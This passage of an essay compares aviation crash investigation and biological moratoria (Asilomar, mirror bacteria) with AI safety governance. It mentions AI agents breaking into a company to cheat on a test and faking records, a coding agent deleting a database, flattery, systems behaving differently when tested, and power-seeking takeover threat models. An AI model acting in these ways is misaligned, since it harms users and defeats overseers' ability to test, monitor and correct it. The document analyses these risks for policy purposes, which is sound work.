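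The second crash helped investigators explain the first. They focused on the cabin mainly because both aircraft had broken up near the top of their climb, and because the changes made after Elba seemed to rule out many other causes. No such comparison is possible after an error that kills the people who would investigate it.

De Havilland redesigned the Comet with thicker skin and new windows, and the new version began airline service in 1958. From 1956, British rules required makers to test a complete cabin for fatigue, using one that had not already been through strength tests. By then Boeing was designing its 707 so that neighbouring parts would take over the load if one part cracked. Modern rules combine this approach with limits on how long each part may stay in service.

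### Fifty years of falling death rates

Arnold Barnett, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has tracked the risk to airline passengers worldwide. The figures below come from MIT News, and the last row is from a later article.

| Period | Passenger boardings for each death | Improvement on the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 | |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 | 2.1 times |
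| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million | 1.7 times |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 2.1 times |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million | 2.9 times |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million | 1.7 times |

The airlines' trade association reports a similar trend for fatal accidents, with one for every 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, compared with one for every 3.5 million in 2012–2016 (IATA, 2026).

Fatal accidents and deaths vary a great deal from year to year. The United Nations aviation agency, ICAO, counted 10 fatal accidents in 2024 and four in 2025, yet deaths rose from 296 to 387 because one crash in 2025 killed 260 people. ICAO (2025) reported 72 deaths for 2023. Accident counts also depend on which flights are included. IATA found eight fatal accidents in 2025, twice as many as ICAO, which counts only scheduled flights.

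These figures do not prove that crash investigations caused the improvement, because engines also became more reliable, and radar and weather forecasts got better. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* puts the 2025 fatal accident rate for the newest generation of airliners at 0.04 per million flights, about a third of the previous generation's rate. Airbus makes some of these aircraft, and the airlines that can afford them may also train their pilots better. But lessons from past crashes also shaped the newer aircraft and the training, so it would be hard to separate the causes.

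### What lets people learn from a crash

The Comet investigators had no recording of the final minutes of either flight. David Warren, an Australian scientist who had worked on the Comet problem, proposed recording pilots' voices in the cockpit. Airliners now carry recorders, built to survive a crash, that store the pilots' conversation and data such as speed, height and control positions.

Someone independent also has to examine the evidence. Under the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international aviation, the country where an accident happens is responsible for investigating it in order to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes separately from the FAA, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the airline.

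This system works less well than its reputation suggests. IATA found that investigators had completed only 63% of reports on accidents in 2019–2023 as the convention requires. The figure was 19% in Africa, whose airlines also had the highest accident rate. But completed reports are not enough to make flying safe. The Commonwealth of Independent States (Russia and some of its neighbours) completed the highest share, 81%, yet its airlines had about twelve times as many accidents per flight as airlines in North Asia, which completed 67%.

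Near misses can reveal a danger before it kills anyone. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never got the warning. In 1976 NASA began collecting confidential reports of such mistakes on the FAA's behalf. It is easier for pilots to be honest with NASA because it has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names from the reports, and the FAA generally does not punish someone who promptly reports an unintentional error.

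Regulators also set limits that a new aircraft must meet before it carries passengers. Koessler and colleagues cite American guidance that a failure which would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. Regulators derived this from the accident record. Airliners had been suffering about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had roughly 100 possible system failures that could destroy it, so each one could have a probability of at most

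(1/1,000,000 × 1/10) ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per hour.

Nobody can test for this directly, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Engineers instead combine the failure rates of parts, as reactor designers do, and correct their estimates when something fails in service. AI developers who wanted a similar limit on takeover attempts would have no accident record to derive it from.

Finally, someone must have the power to ground a whole fleet. Otherwise, passengers remain in danger while investigators work out what went wrong.

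### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation had all these protections by 2018, yet two new airliners crashed within five months for much the same reason. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157.

The MAX's engines were larger and further forward than those on earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that moved part of the tail to bring the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. On both fatal flights, the sensor in use gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to pull it up. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

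Boeing considered a single sensor acceptable because it assumed pilots would recognise a false activation and correct it within about four seconds. In 2020 a committee of the US House of Representatives reported that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing had withheld this from the FAA. The FAA had also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. Regulators commonly do this because manufacturers know their aircraft best, but here it left the FAA with a poor understanding of MCAS. During development, Boeing had changed the software so that it could move the tail about four times as far as first planned.

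The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault while a different crew was flying it. They switched off the motors that moved the tail and landed safely. They left important details out of their written report, including how they had solved the problem, and the next crew took off with the fault still present.

Investigators recovered Lion Air's flight data recorder within days. The FAA then ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond to a false activation. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that without a software fix the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA nevertheless let the fleet fly while Boeing worked on the fix. The Ethiopian pilots did switch off the motors, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand. They turned the motors back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

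Regulators around the world grounded the MAX within days of the second crash. The FAA, one of the last to act, kept it grounded until November 2020. By then Boeing had made MCAS compare both sensors and push the nose down only once each time the sensors detected a problem.

In 1954 BOAC grounded its Comets after one crash that nobody could explain, then flew them again because its experts thought they had dealt with every plausible cause. After the first 737 MAX crash, experts understood the main cause from the flight recorders and the investigation, but the FAA was too slow to use its power to ground the planes. OpenAI's staff made a similar mistake in June 2026, when they correctly identified misbehaving agents but let the run continue.

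The MAX also shows that danger can return in a mature industry. Its two crashes came within two years of its entering service, as the Comet's had, even though airline travel as a whole was by then safer than ever. The years after AGI could likewise include several dangerous periods, one for each new kind of system.

### LeCun's turbojet comparison

In May 2024, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used the history of aviation to argue against early alarm about superintelligence. He wrote on X that working urgently on how to control such systems was like working urgently in 1925 on how to control aircraft that carry hundreds of people across oceans at nearly the speed of sound. In his view, engineers could hardly have made those aircraft safe before anyone had invented the turbojet. They did it later, through decades of careful design and gradual improvement.

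The Comet supports part of this argument. Nobody in 1925 could have foreseen the trouble with its windows, and de Havilland's engineers missed it even with finished aircraft to examine. After the Elba crash, a committee tried to imagine every possible cause but missed the actual one. Researchers studying systems that do not exist yet will probably miss important faults in the same way.

But LeCun's argument also assumes that people can recover from the early failures. Two Comets carrying passengers broke up before engineers understood the problem. Aviation can continue after even a deadly crash. The wreckage and recordings usually survive, and investigators can take months to study them. The next aircraft is nearly identical to the one that crashed, so what they learn applies to it directly.

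An aircraft also does not perform better because it is being tested. De Havilland's test section came closest to an exception, because early tests strengthened it. But that was an unintended effect on the metal, and a test on a different cabin exposed it. More tests might not expose an AI system that recognised them, because it could pass every new one too.

AI failures differ greatly in how well they meet these conditions.

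| AI failure | Can everyone else carry on? | Can people study what happened? | Will the lesson apply to the next system? | Could the system behave differently in tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent deletes a customer's database | Yes | Yes, from logs | Usually | Possibly, but people would soon notice in normal use |
| Agents break into a company to cheat on a test | Yes, if they do not spread far | Mostly, though agents may fake some records | Partly | Yes |
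| A downloadable model helps someone make a deadly virus | Perhaps not | Partly, because the person may have run it in private | Yes, but people can still use the old model | Possibly, but a well-behaved model could also be misused |
| A system seeks power once it expects to succeed | Not if it succeeds | Not if it succeeds | Nobody would be able to apply it | Yes |

Trial and error should work for deleted databases and for most faults in everyday AI products. It should also help with break-ins by AI agents, as long as the agents leave readable records and outsiders can still lock them out. People can learn about takeovers only from failed attempts, the equivalent of aviation's near misses, and a system that waits until it can succeed would not provide any.

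### OpenAI's defence of gradual release

OpenAI expects AGI to arrive gradually, so it releases increasingly capable models and learns from each, a practice it calls iterative deployment. It was more cautious in 2019, when it held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for nine months, even though the model was very weak by today's standards. It now argues that releasing models shows how people misuse them and gives society time to adapt.

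OpenAI has discovered some problems with its models after releasing them. It initially worried most about political disinformation from its language models, but after releasing GPT-3 it also found customers using it to advertise dubious medical products. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI's tests before release had not measured flattery, though some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off. The company began withdrawing the update within days and later added tests for flattery. The problem suited trial and error because OpenAI could restore the earlier model and study users' conversations with the faulty one.

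The July break-in is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's argument, because it mostly involved a model the company never meant to release. A developer that releases its products gradually can still encounter a new danger in its own laboratory, before customers have had a chance to reveal it.

Gradual release also requires enough time between models to correct faults, which aviation had. The redesigned Comet took four years to enter service, and the MAX was grounded for 20 months. A software company can correct many faults much faster than an aircraft maker can, but it also releases new models much faster.

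### Reporting duties for AI in 2026

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

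The definition of an incident is narrow. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, so a break-in that hurts nobody might not qualify on that ground. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can qualify without injuring anyone, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

The European Union's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for the first report, including two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

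These deadlines cannot make a developer notice an incident sooner. OpenAI took nine days to link the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. A report to one government also may not warn the victim, who might be in another country, as the operators of Australia's Medicare portal were.

Neither law creates an AI equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board. The outside researchers who investigated OpenAI in August needed the company's cooperation, whereas air crash investigators have legal powers to obtain evidence. The reports go to officials first, and California plans to publish only anonymous summaries, beginning in 2027. Some secrecy is sensible, because a detailed account of an escape could help criminals or other AI agents repeat it. But a rival developer might be running its models with the same weakness and would need the warning within days, just as TWA's pilots needed United's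 warning. A neutral organisation like NASA could collect reports from employees of every AI company and pass each warning privately to the other companies, without waiting for an injury or deciding who was to blame.

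## Recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria: stopping before release

A microbe that escapes from a laboratory may multiply and spread before anyone notices, and regulators cannot ground it as they would a faulty aircraft. Biologists have therefore sometimes agreed to a moratorium, which halts experiments before they begin and lasts until stated conditions hold. The best-known one began in 1974 and led to a conference at Asilomar in California. According to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, people have since asked about both gene editing and AI, "Is this another Asilomar moment?"

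### The experiments that biologists put off in 1974

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, joined DNA from a monkey virus to DNA from bacteria. The virus carried tumour genes, and a colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that they might get into *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg had not planned to put the new DNA into bacteria. But according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, he held off on further work with it because he could not be certain that his staff were safe.

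Other scientists soon showed that genes moved into *E. coli* would work there. In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues responded with a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. They asked scientists only to think carefully before putting other animal DNA into bacteria.

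The eleven scientists admitted that their concern was based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that a halt would delay worthwhile research. They also asked for an international meeting early the next year to review the evidence, so anyone who joined the halt could expect a decision within months.

Many scientists disliked the request, but Berg (2004) writes in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that everyone followed it. Nobody inspected the laboratories, so he can only mean that no violation was discovered.

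### Precautions matched to the risk

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in February 1975, along with some lawyers and 16 journalists. The scientists had very little data, but most agreed that the research should resume, with stricter precautions for experiments that seemed more dangerous. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of precaution. The lowest required scientists to wear laboratory coats and not eat, drink or smoke at work. The highest required them to work behind air locks, shower on the way out, and treat all air and waste before it left the building.

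The conference put more trust in biological barriers than in walls. Scientists could use weakened bacteria that would struggle to live anywhere but in a laboratory, so that an escape would usually come to nothing. Under the rules that followed, one grade of weakened *E. coli* had to be so feeble that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside. That sounds very safe, but a litre of dense culture can contain a trillion bacteria. If someone spilled it, about 10,000 would survive:

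1,000,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 10,000.

This is one reason the scale of an experiment mattered. The conference asked scientists to keep deferring experiments of more than ten litres if the bacteria could make something harmful. It also asked them to defer work with toxin genes and with DNA from the most dangerous pathogens.

In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these proposals into detailed rules, which it could enforce by withholding grants. Congress considered several bills to regulate the research, including one that would have stopped all of it until the risk was assessed, but passed none. Most companies followed the rules voluntarily.

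### Loosening the rules as evidence came in

The Asilomar statement had said that precautions should be strictest at the beginning and change as people learned more. Donald Fredrickson, who directed the NIH at the time, recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that within six months the NIH's rules clearly needed revision. But the NIH had no written procedure for revising them, and they barely changed for two and a half years while hearings, lawsuits and government reviews went on. One lawsuit sought to block a planned NIH experiment to measure the risk.

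Fredrickson also thought the molecular biologists should have consulted more experts on infection, who knew how unlikely the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was to cause an epidemic. The risk experiment went ahead, and it also reassured people. Bacteria carrying a mouse virus's DNA were much less infectious to mice than the virus itself.

The NIH relaxed its rules in January 1979 and twice more in 1980. In July 1981 it exempted most work with the standard strain, which about 80% of studies used. Two scientists wanted to make the remaining rules voluntary, but in 1982 the NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them compulsory for institutions that received NIH funding (Johnson, 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*).

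By Berg's account, scientists have since done hundreds of millions of these experiments without any documented harm to public health. There was probably no catastrophe to prevent, so Asilomar is weak evidence that a moratorium can prevent one. It is better evidence that scientists can pause, learn more and resume without ruining their field. Stopping was still reasonable given what they knew in 1974.

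### The people and questions that Asilomar left out

Critics object that the scientists at Asilomar made the rules for their own work. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that they "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." Issues in Science and Technology's *CRISPR Democracy* quotes him and adds that almost all the scientists came from rich countries, mainly the United States. They concentrated on accidental escapes, which they knew how to discuss. The organisers kept biological weapons and ethics off the agenda, and the conference did not consider what would happen if companies released modified organisms on purpose. Farmers and environmental groups later fought over genetically modified crops for decades.

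Berg replies that most of these issues were still far off, whereas scientists were about to do the experiments and needed to know whether they were safe. He thinks they had to concentrate on safety because they had only three days. This is a fair defence of the conference's agenda, but it does not justify leaving the other questions to the same people later. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that Asilomar's particular rules mattered less than its real legacy, the idea that scientists should govern themselves.

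A wider debate also has drawbacks. Fredrickson held public hearings against the wishes of many scientists, and he thought they were the only way to calm people down. But he also blamed "dangerous overreaction" for delaying changes that the evidence supported. For a halt to end when the evidence supports ending it, the public needs a say in the conditions for ending it before it starts. Otherwise people who never accepted those conditions will reopen the argument when scientists want to resume.

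Scientists did discuss biological warfare at a fiftieth-anniversary meeting in 2025, according to *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, a Los Angeles Review of Books article by a historian who took part.

### A smallpox death in Birmingham

Containment can fail even when everyone knows the microbe is deadly. In August 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, caught smallpox. The world's last natural case had been in Somalia ten months earlier. Parker worked one floor above a laboratory that studied the virus, and her strain matched one the laboratory had been handling. She died in September. Her mother also caught the disease but recovered.

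A government inquiry concluded that the virus had come from the laboratory, probably through an air duct. A court later rejected the case against the university, and nobody has established how the virus reached her. The World Health Organization had already been unhappy with the precautions at the laboratory, which was due to close at the end of the year.

Officials could protect the public by tracing and vaccinating her contacts, because the vaccine worked and people with smallpox usually have an obvious rash by the time they are most infectious. Governments afterwards moved the remaining stocks of the virus to two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. A single case can't show how often laboratories leak, but this one shows that a laboratory can release a virus by a route its staff don't know about. That is a good reason not to rely on containment for a microbe that nobody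 could stop after its release.

### The dispute over gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. The dispute is about the small part of it that makes dangerous viruses more infectious or more deadly. Supporters say this work helps scientists recognise natural viruses that might start a pandemic and prepare vaccines in time. Opponents say it could itself start a pandemic, through an accident or because somebody misuses the published results.

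In 2011, two teams reported that they had made a bird flu virus spread more easily between mammals. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days. They extended the halt to about a year, then resumed in countries that had decided on safety rules. In 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the United States government stopped funding some experiments on flu and two coronaviruses. It ended this pause in 2017 and set up a panel to review proposals instead. Few projects reached the panel, and critics thought its scope was too narrow.

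The COVID-19 pandemic made the dispute much more bitter, because people still disagree about whether the virus came from a laboratory. A stricter federal policy, issued in 2024, was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed the executive order that is the basis of the current American approach. It ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries that the government thinks lack proper oversight. It also suspended such research within the United States until officials replaced the 2024 policy. They were given 120 days to do so and missed the deadline. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal research grants for up to five years. The order also asked officials for a plan to cover privately funded research, which federal rules had mostly not covered.

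These pauses have been less stable than the one in 1974, partly because scientists disagree about which experiments should be paused. A rule covering any change that might make a virus more infectious could stop ordinary vaccine research, while a narrower rule may miss the next dangerous experiment. They also disagree widely about how valuable the research is, so some would think even a clear rule blocked far too much useful work.

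### Why mirror bacteria might be impossible to recall

Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, which are mirror images like a pair of gloves. All known life uses the left-handed form in its proteins and the right-handed form in its DNA. A mirror bacterium would have all these molecules reversed. Evolution could not turn an ordinary bacterium into one, and nobody has made one in a laboratory.

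In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in Science that nobody should create mirror bacteria (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). A 299-page technical report accompanied the warning (Zimmer, 2024). Some of the scientists had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. Kate Adamala, for instance, had worked towards mirror cells before she changed her mind (Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*). Most of the group were sceptical of the danger at first. The group thought that making such a bacterium would take at least another decade and a lot of money.

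Their reasoning starts with the immune system, which recognises microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules. Mirror bacteria would have molecules with reversed shapes, so the immune systems of people, animals and plants may respond to them weakly or not at all. Bacteria regularly get into the body through small wounds and the lining of the gut, and healthy people normally clear them. They might not clear mirror bacteria, which could then multiply and kill the infected person.

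Outside the body, ordinary bacteria have many natural enemies, including viruses that infect them and microbes that eat them. Most of these enemies also depend on molecular shape, so mirror bacteria might escape them and spread through soil and water. People and crops could then be infected repeatedly from their surroundings, even if doctors treated each patient well.

Adamala and colleagues considered whether people could repair the harm. Scientists might develop antibiotics that worked on mirror bacteria, or breed resistant crops. But they concluded that such measures could protect only a fraction of what was at risk, because nobody could treat every forest, field and ocean, and the bacteria would evolve as they spread. Scientists could also design the bacteria to depend on something found only in a laboratory, as the Asilomar rules encouraged. The group thought this was not enough, because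 the bacteria might evolve to survive without it, people make mistakes, and someone else might copy the work without the safeguards.

The warning is uncertain. Nobody has observed a mirror bacterium, and it might do badly in nature because much of the available food would have the wrong shape. The group acknowledged this problem but thought that enough usable food exists in many places. Reversed molecules could also make it harder for a bacterium to infect ordinary cells, as British scientific advisers have pointed out, according to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*. The group could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, which is a much weaker claim than predicting them.

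That weaker claim is enough to justify a moratorium because the group also expected little benefit from mirror bacteria. Mirror molecules could be useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make them without a living mirror cell. Adamala and colleagues therefore asked governments not to permit research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and funders not to pay for it. They also proposed limits on some of the steps toward creating them, but wanted other research on mirror molecules to continue without new restrictions.

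The 1974 letter asked scientists to wait until they knew more, whereas Adamala and colleagues asked them never to make mirror life unless compelling evidence shows that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Such evidence may be hard to get, since nobody can test the finished organism without making it. The group recommends studying how the immune system reacts to individual mirror molecules. The results might increase or reduce the concern, but they could not show how a whole organism would behave in the wild.

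### From a warning to policy

The warning led to meetings at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, the University of Manchester and the US National Academies. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the scientists behind the warning did not believe anyone was still trying to create mirror bacteria. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records a workshop on the science, the risks and possible rules. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, through which those scientists had been organising meetings, requested the workshop, so some of this activity does not independently confirm their fears.

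In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, because laboratories had built several of its basic parts (BBC Science Focus). Researchers, funders and policymakers have signed a statement saying that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Some of the statement's organisers, writing for Think Global Health, say that scientists' restraint is not enough and that governments need to turn it into lasting policy. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. Specialists met again at the National University of Singapore on 28 September.

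The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published the most detailed plan in July. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue that governments must act before the first mirror organism exists, because containment might become impossible as soon as one is created. They expect few reliable warning signs. Someone might still create one because they doubt the danger, think they can control it or want a weapon.

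They recommend that the United States work openly with China and promise never to make mirror life, even if it suspects another country of doing so. This follows from the biology. A country that made its own mirror bacteria would gain no protection from a rival's, and it would double the number of places from which they might escape. The same reasoning may apply to AI systems, but only to those that their makers cannot control, because a government might gain a great deal by having a controllable system before its rivals.

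### Would a moratorium on AI hold?

The table compares the halt of 1974, the proposed ban on mirror bacteria and a possible moratorium on the most capable AI systems.

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Mirror bacteria, 2026 | Advanced AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | A small group of specialists | Apparently nobody is trying | A few leading companies, with others close behind |
| Commercial pressure | Weak, with no products yet | Weak | Very strong |
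| Ease of verification | Poor, apart from work that a funder could review | Poor, because a laboratory is easy to hide | Better for large training runs, poor for smaller experiments |
| Can people recognise the danger before creation? | Partly, though they overestimated it | In outline, from known biology | Only roughly, because developers cannot predict every ability |
| Cost of stopping | A few months' delay to some experiments | Low | High |

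A moratorium on an irreversible step fails if even one actor takes the step, so the number of actors matters a great deal. Suppose each actor has a 5% chance of breaking the agreement, independently of the others. With ten actors, the chance that all of them keep it is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%,

but with a hundred it is under 1%. In practice, one violation makes others more likely, which makes the position worse. Those who asked for the halt in 1974 included many of the people most able to break it, and the same is true of the mirror bacteria warning. AI is less favourable. Several heads of AI companies have supported slowing down, but others have not, and developers of open models may be only months behind the leaders.

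Commercial pressure was weak in 1974 because, as the Asilomar statement noted, recombinant DNA had no practical uses yet, but the pressure grew quickly. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces both the fear and the excitement about recombinant DNA to experiments that two of Berg's students planned at Stanford. In 1977 a San Francisco team racing to copy an insulin gene used material that the NIH had not yet approved, and had to repeat the work. Berg doubts that a conference like Asilomar would succeed on issues where people have money at stake or hold irreconcilable moral views. AI companies already sell the systems that a moratorium would restrict, so his doubt applies more strongly to them than to biologists in 1974.

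The history of biological weapons shows the danger of relying on promises that nobody can check. In 1982 the NIH's advisory committee decided that its rules did not need to forbid the use of recombinant DNA in weapons, because a 1972 treaty already banned biological weapons. The treaty had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, which had signed it, was secretly breaking it on a huge scale, partly with genetic engineering. AI could be easier to check in one respect, since training the largest models takes buildings full of specialised chips that use as much electricity as a town. Inspectors could count the chips and ask what they are being used for. They would find it much harder to notice a company improving an existing model with a modest amount of computing, or hiding a better training method.

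Biologists can describe a mirror bacterium before anyone makes one, so they can say exactly what they want to forbid. AI developers cannot say in advance which model will be able to take over, so a moratorium would have to use a rough substitute, such as a limit on computing power, and would probably stop some harmless models while missing some dangerous ones. However, AI developers may have a chance to stop after making a dangerous model, which is unlikely with mirror bacteria, according to the RAND report. If the laboratory can contain the model, they can study it and delete it before they publish its weights or connect it to anything important.

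The hardest difference to overcome is how much would be lost by stopping. If AI could speed up medicine, a long halt would mean more deaths, and companies and governments would also fear losing ground to rivals. The biologists limited their losses by stopping very little research. In 1974 they deferred two kinds of experiment, and the mirror bacteria group left almost all research on mirror molecules alone. AI developers could try something similarly narrow, such as banning models from designing and training their successors without human approval, while still selling ordinary products. The gain-of-function dispute suggests they would then argue about where AI assistance ends and unsupervised design begins.

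They would also need to agree on what would end the halt. Biologists could test weakened bacteria in animals and relax the rules when they found no harm. AI developers would need a test that a very capable system could not recognise, or a way to read its aims directly. If nobody can describe either in enough detail for rivals to accept the result, a temporary moratorium could easily become permanent, or collapse when one of them loses patience.
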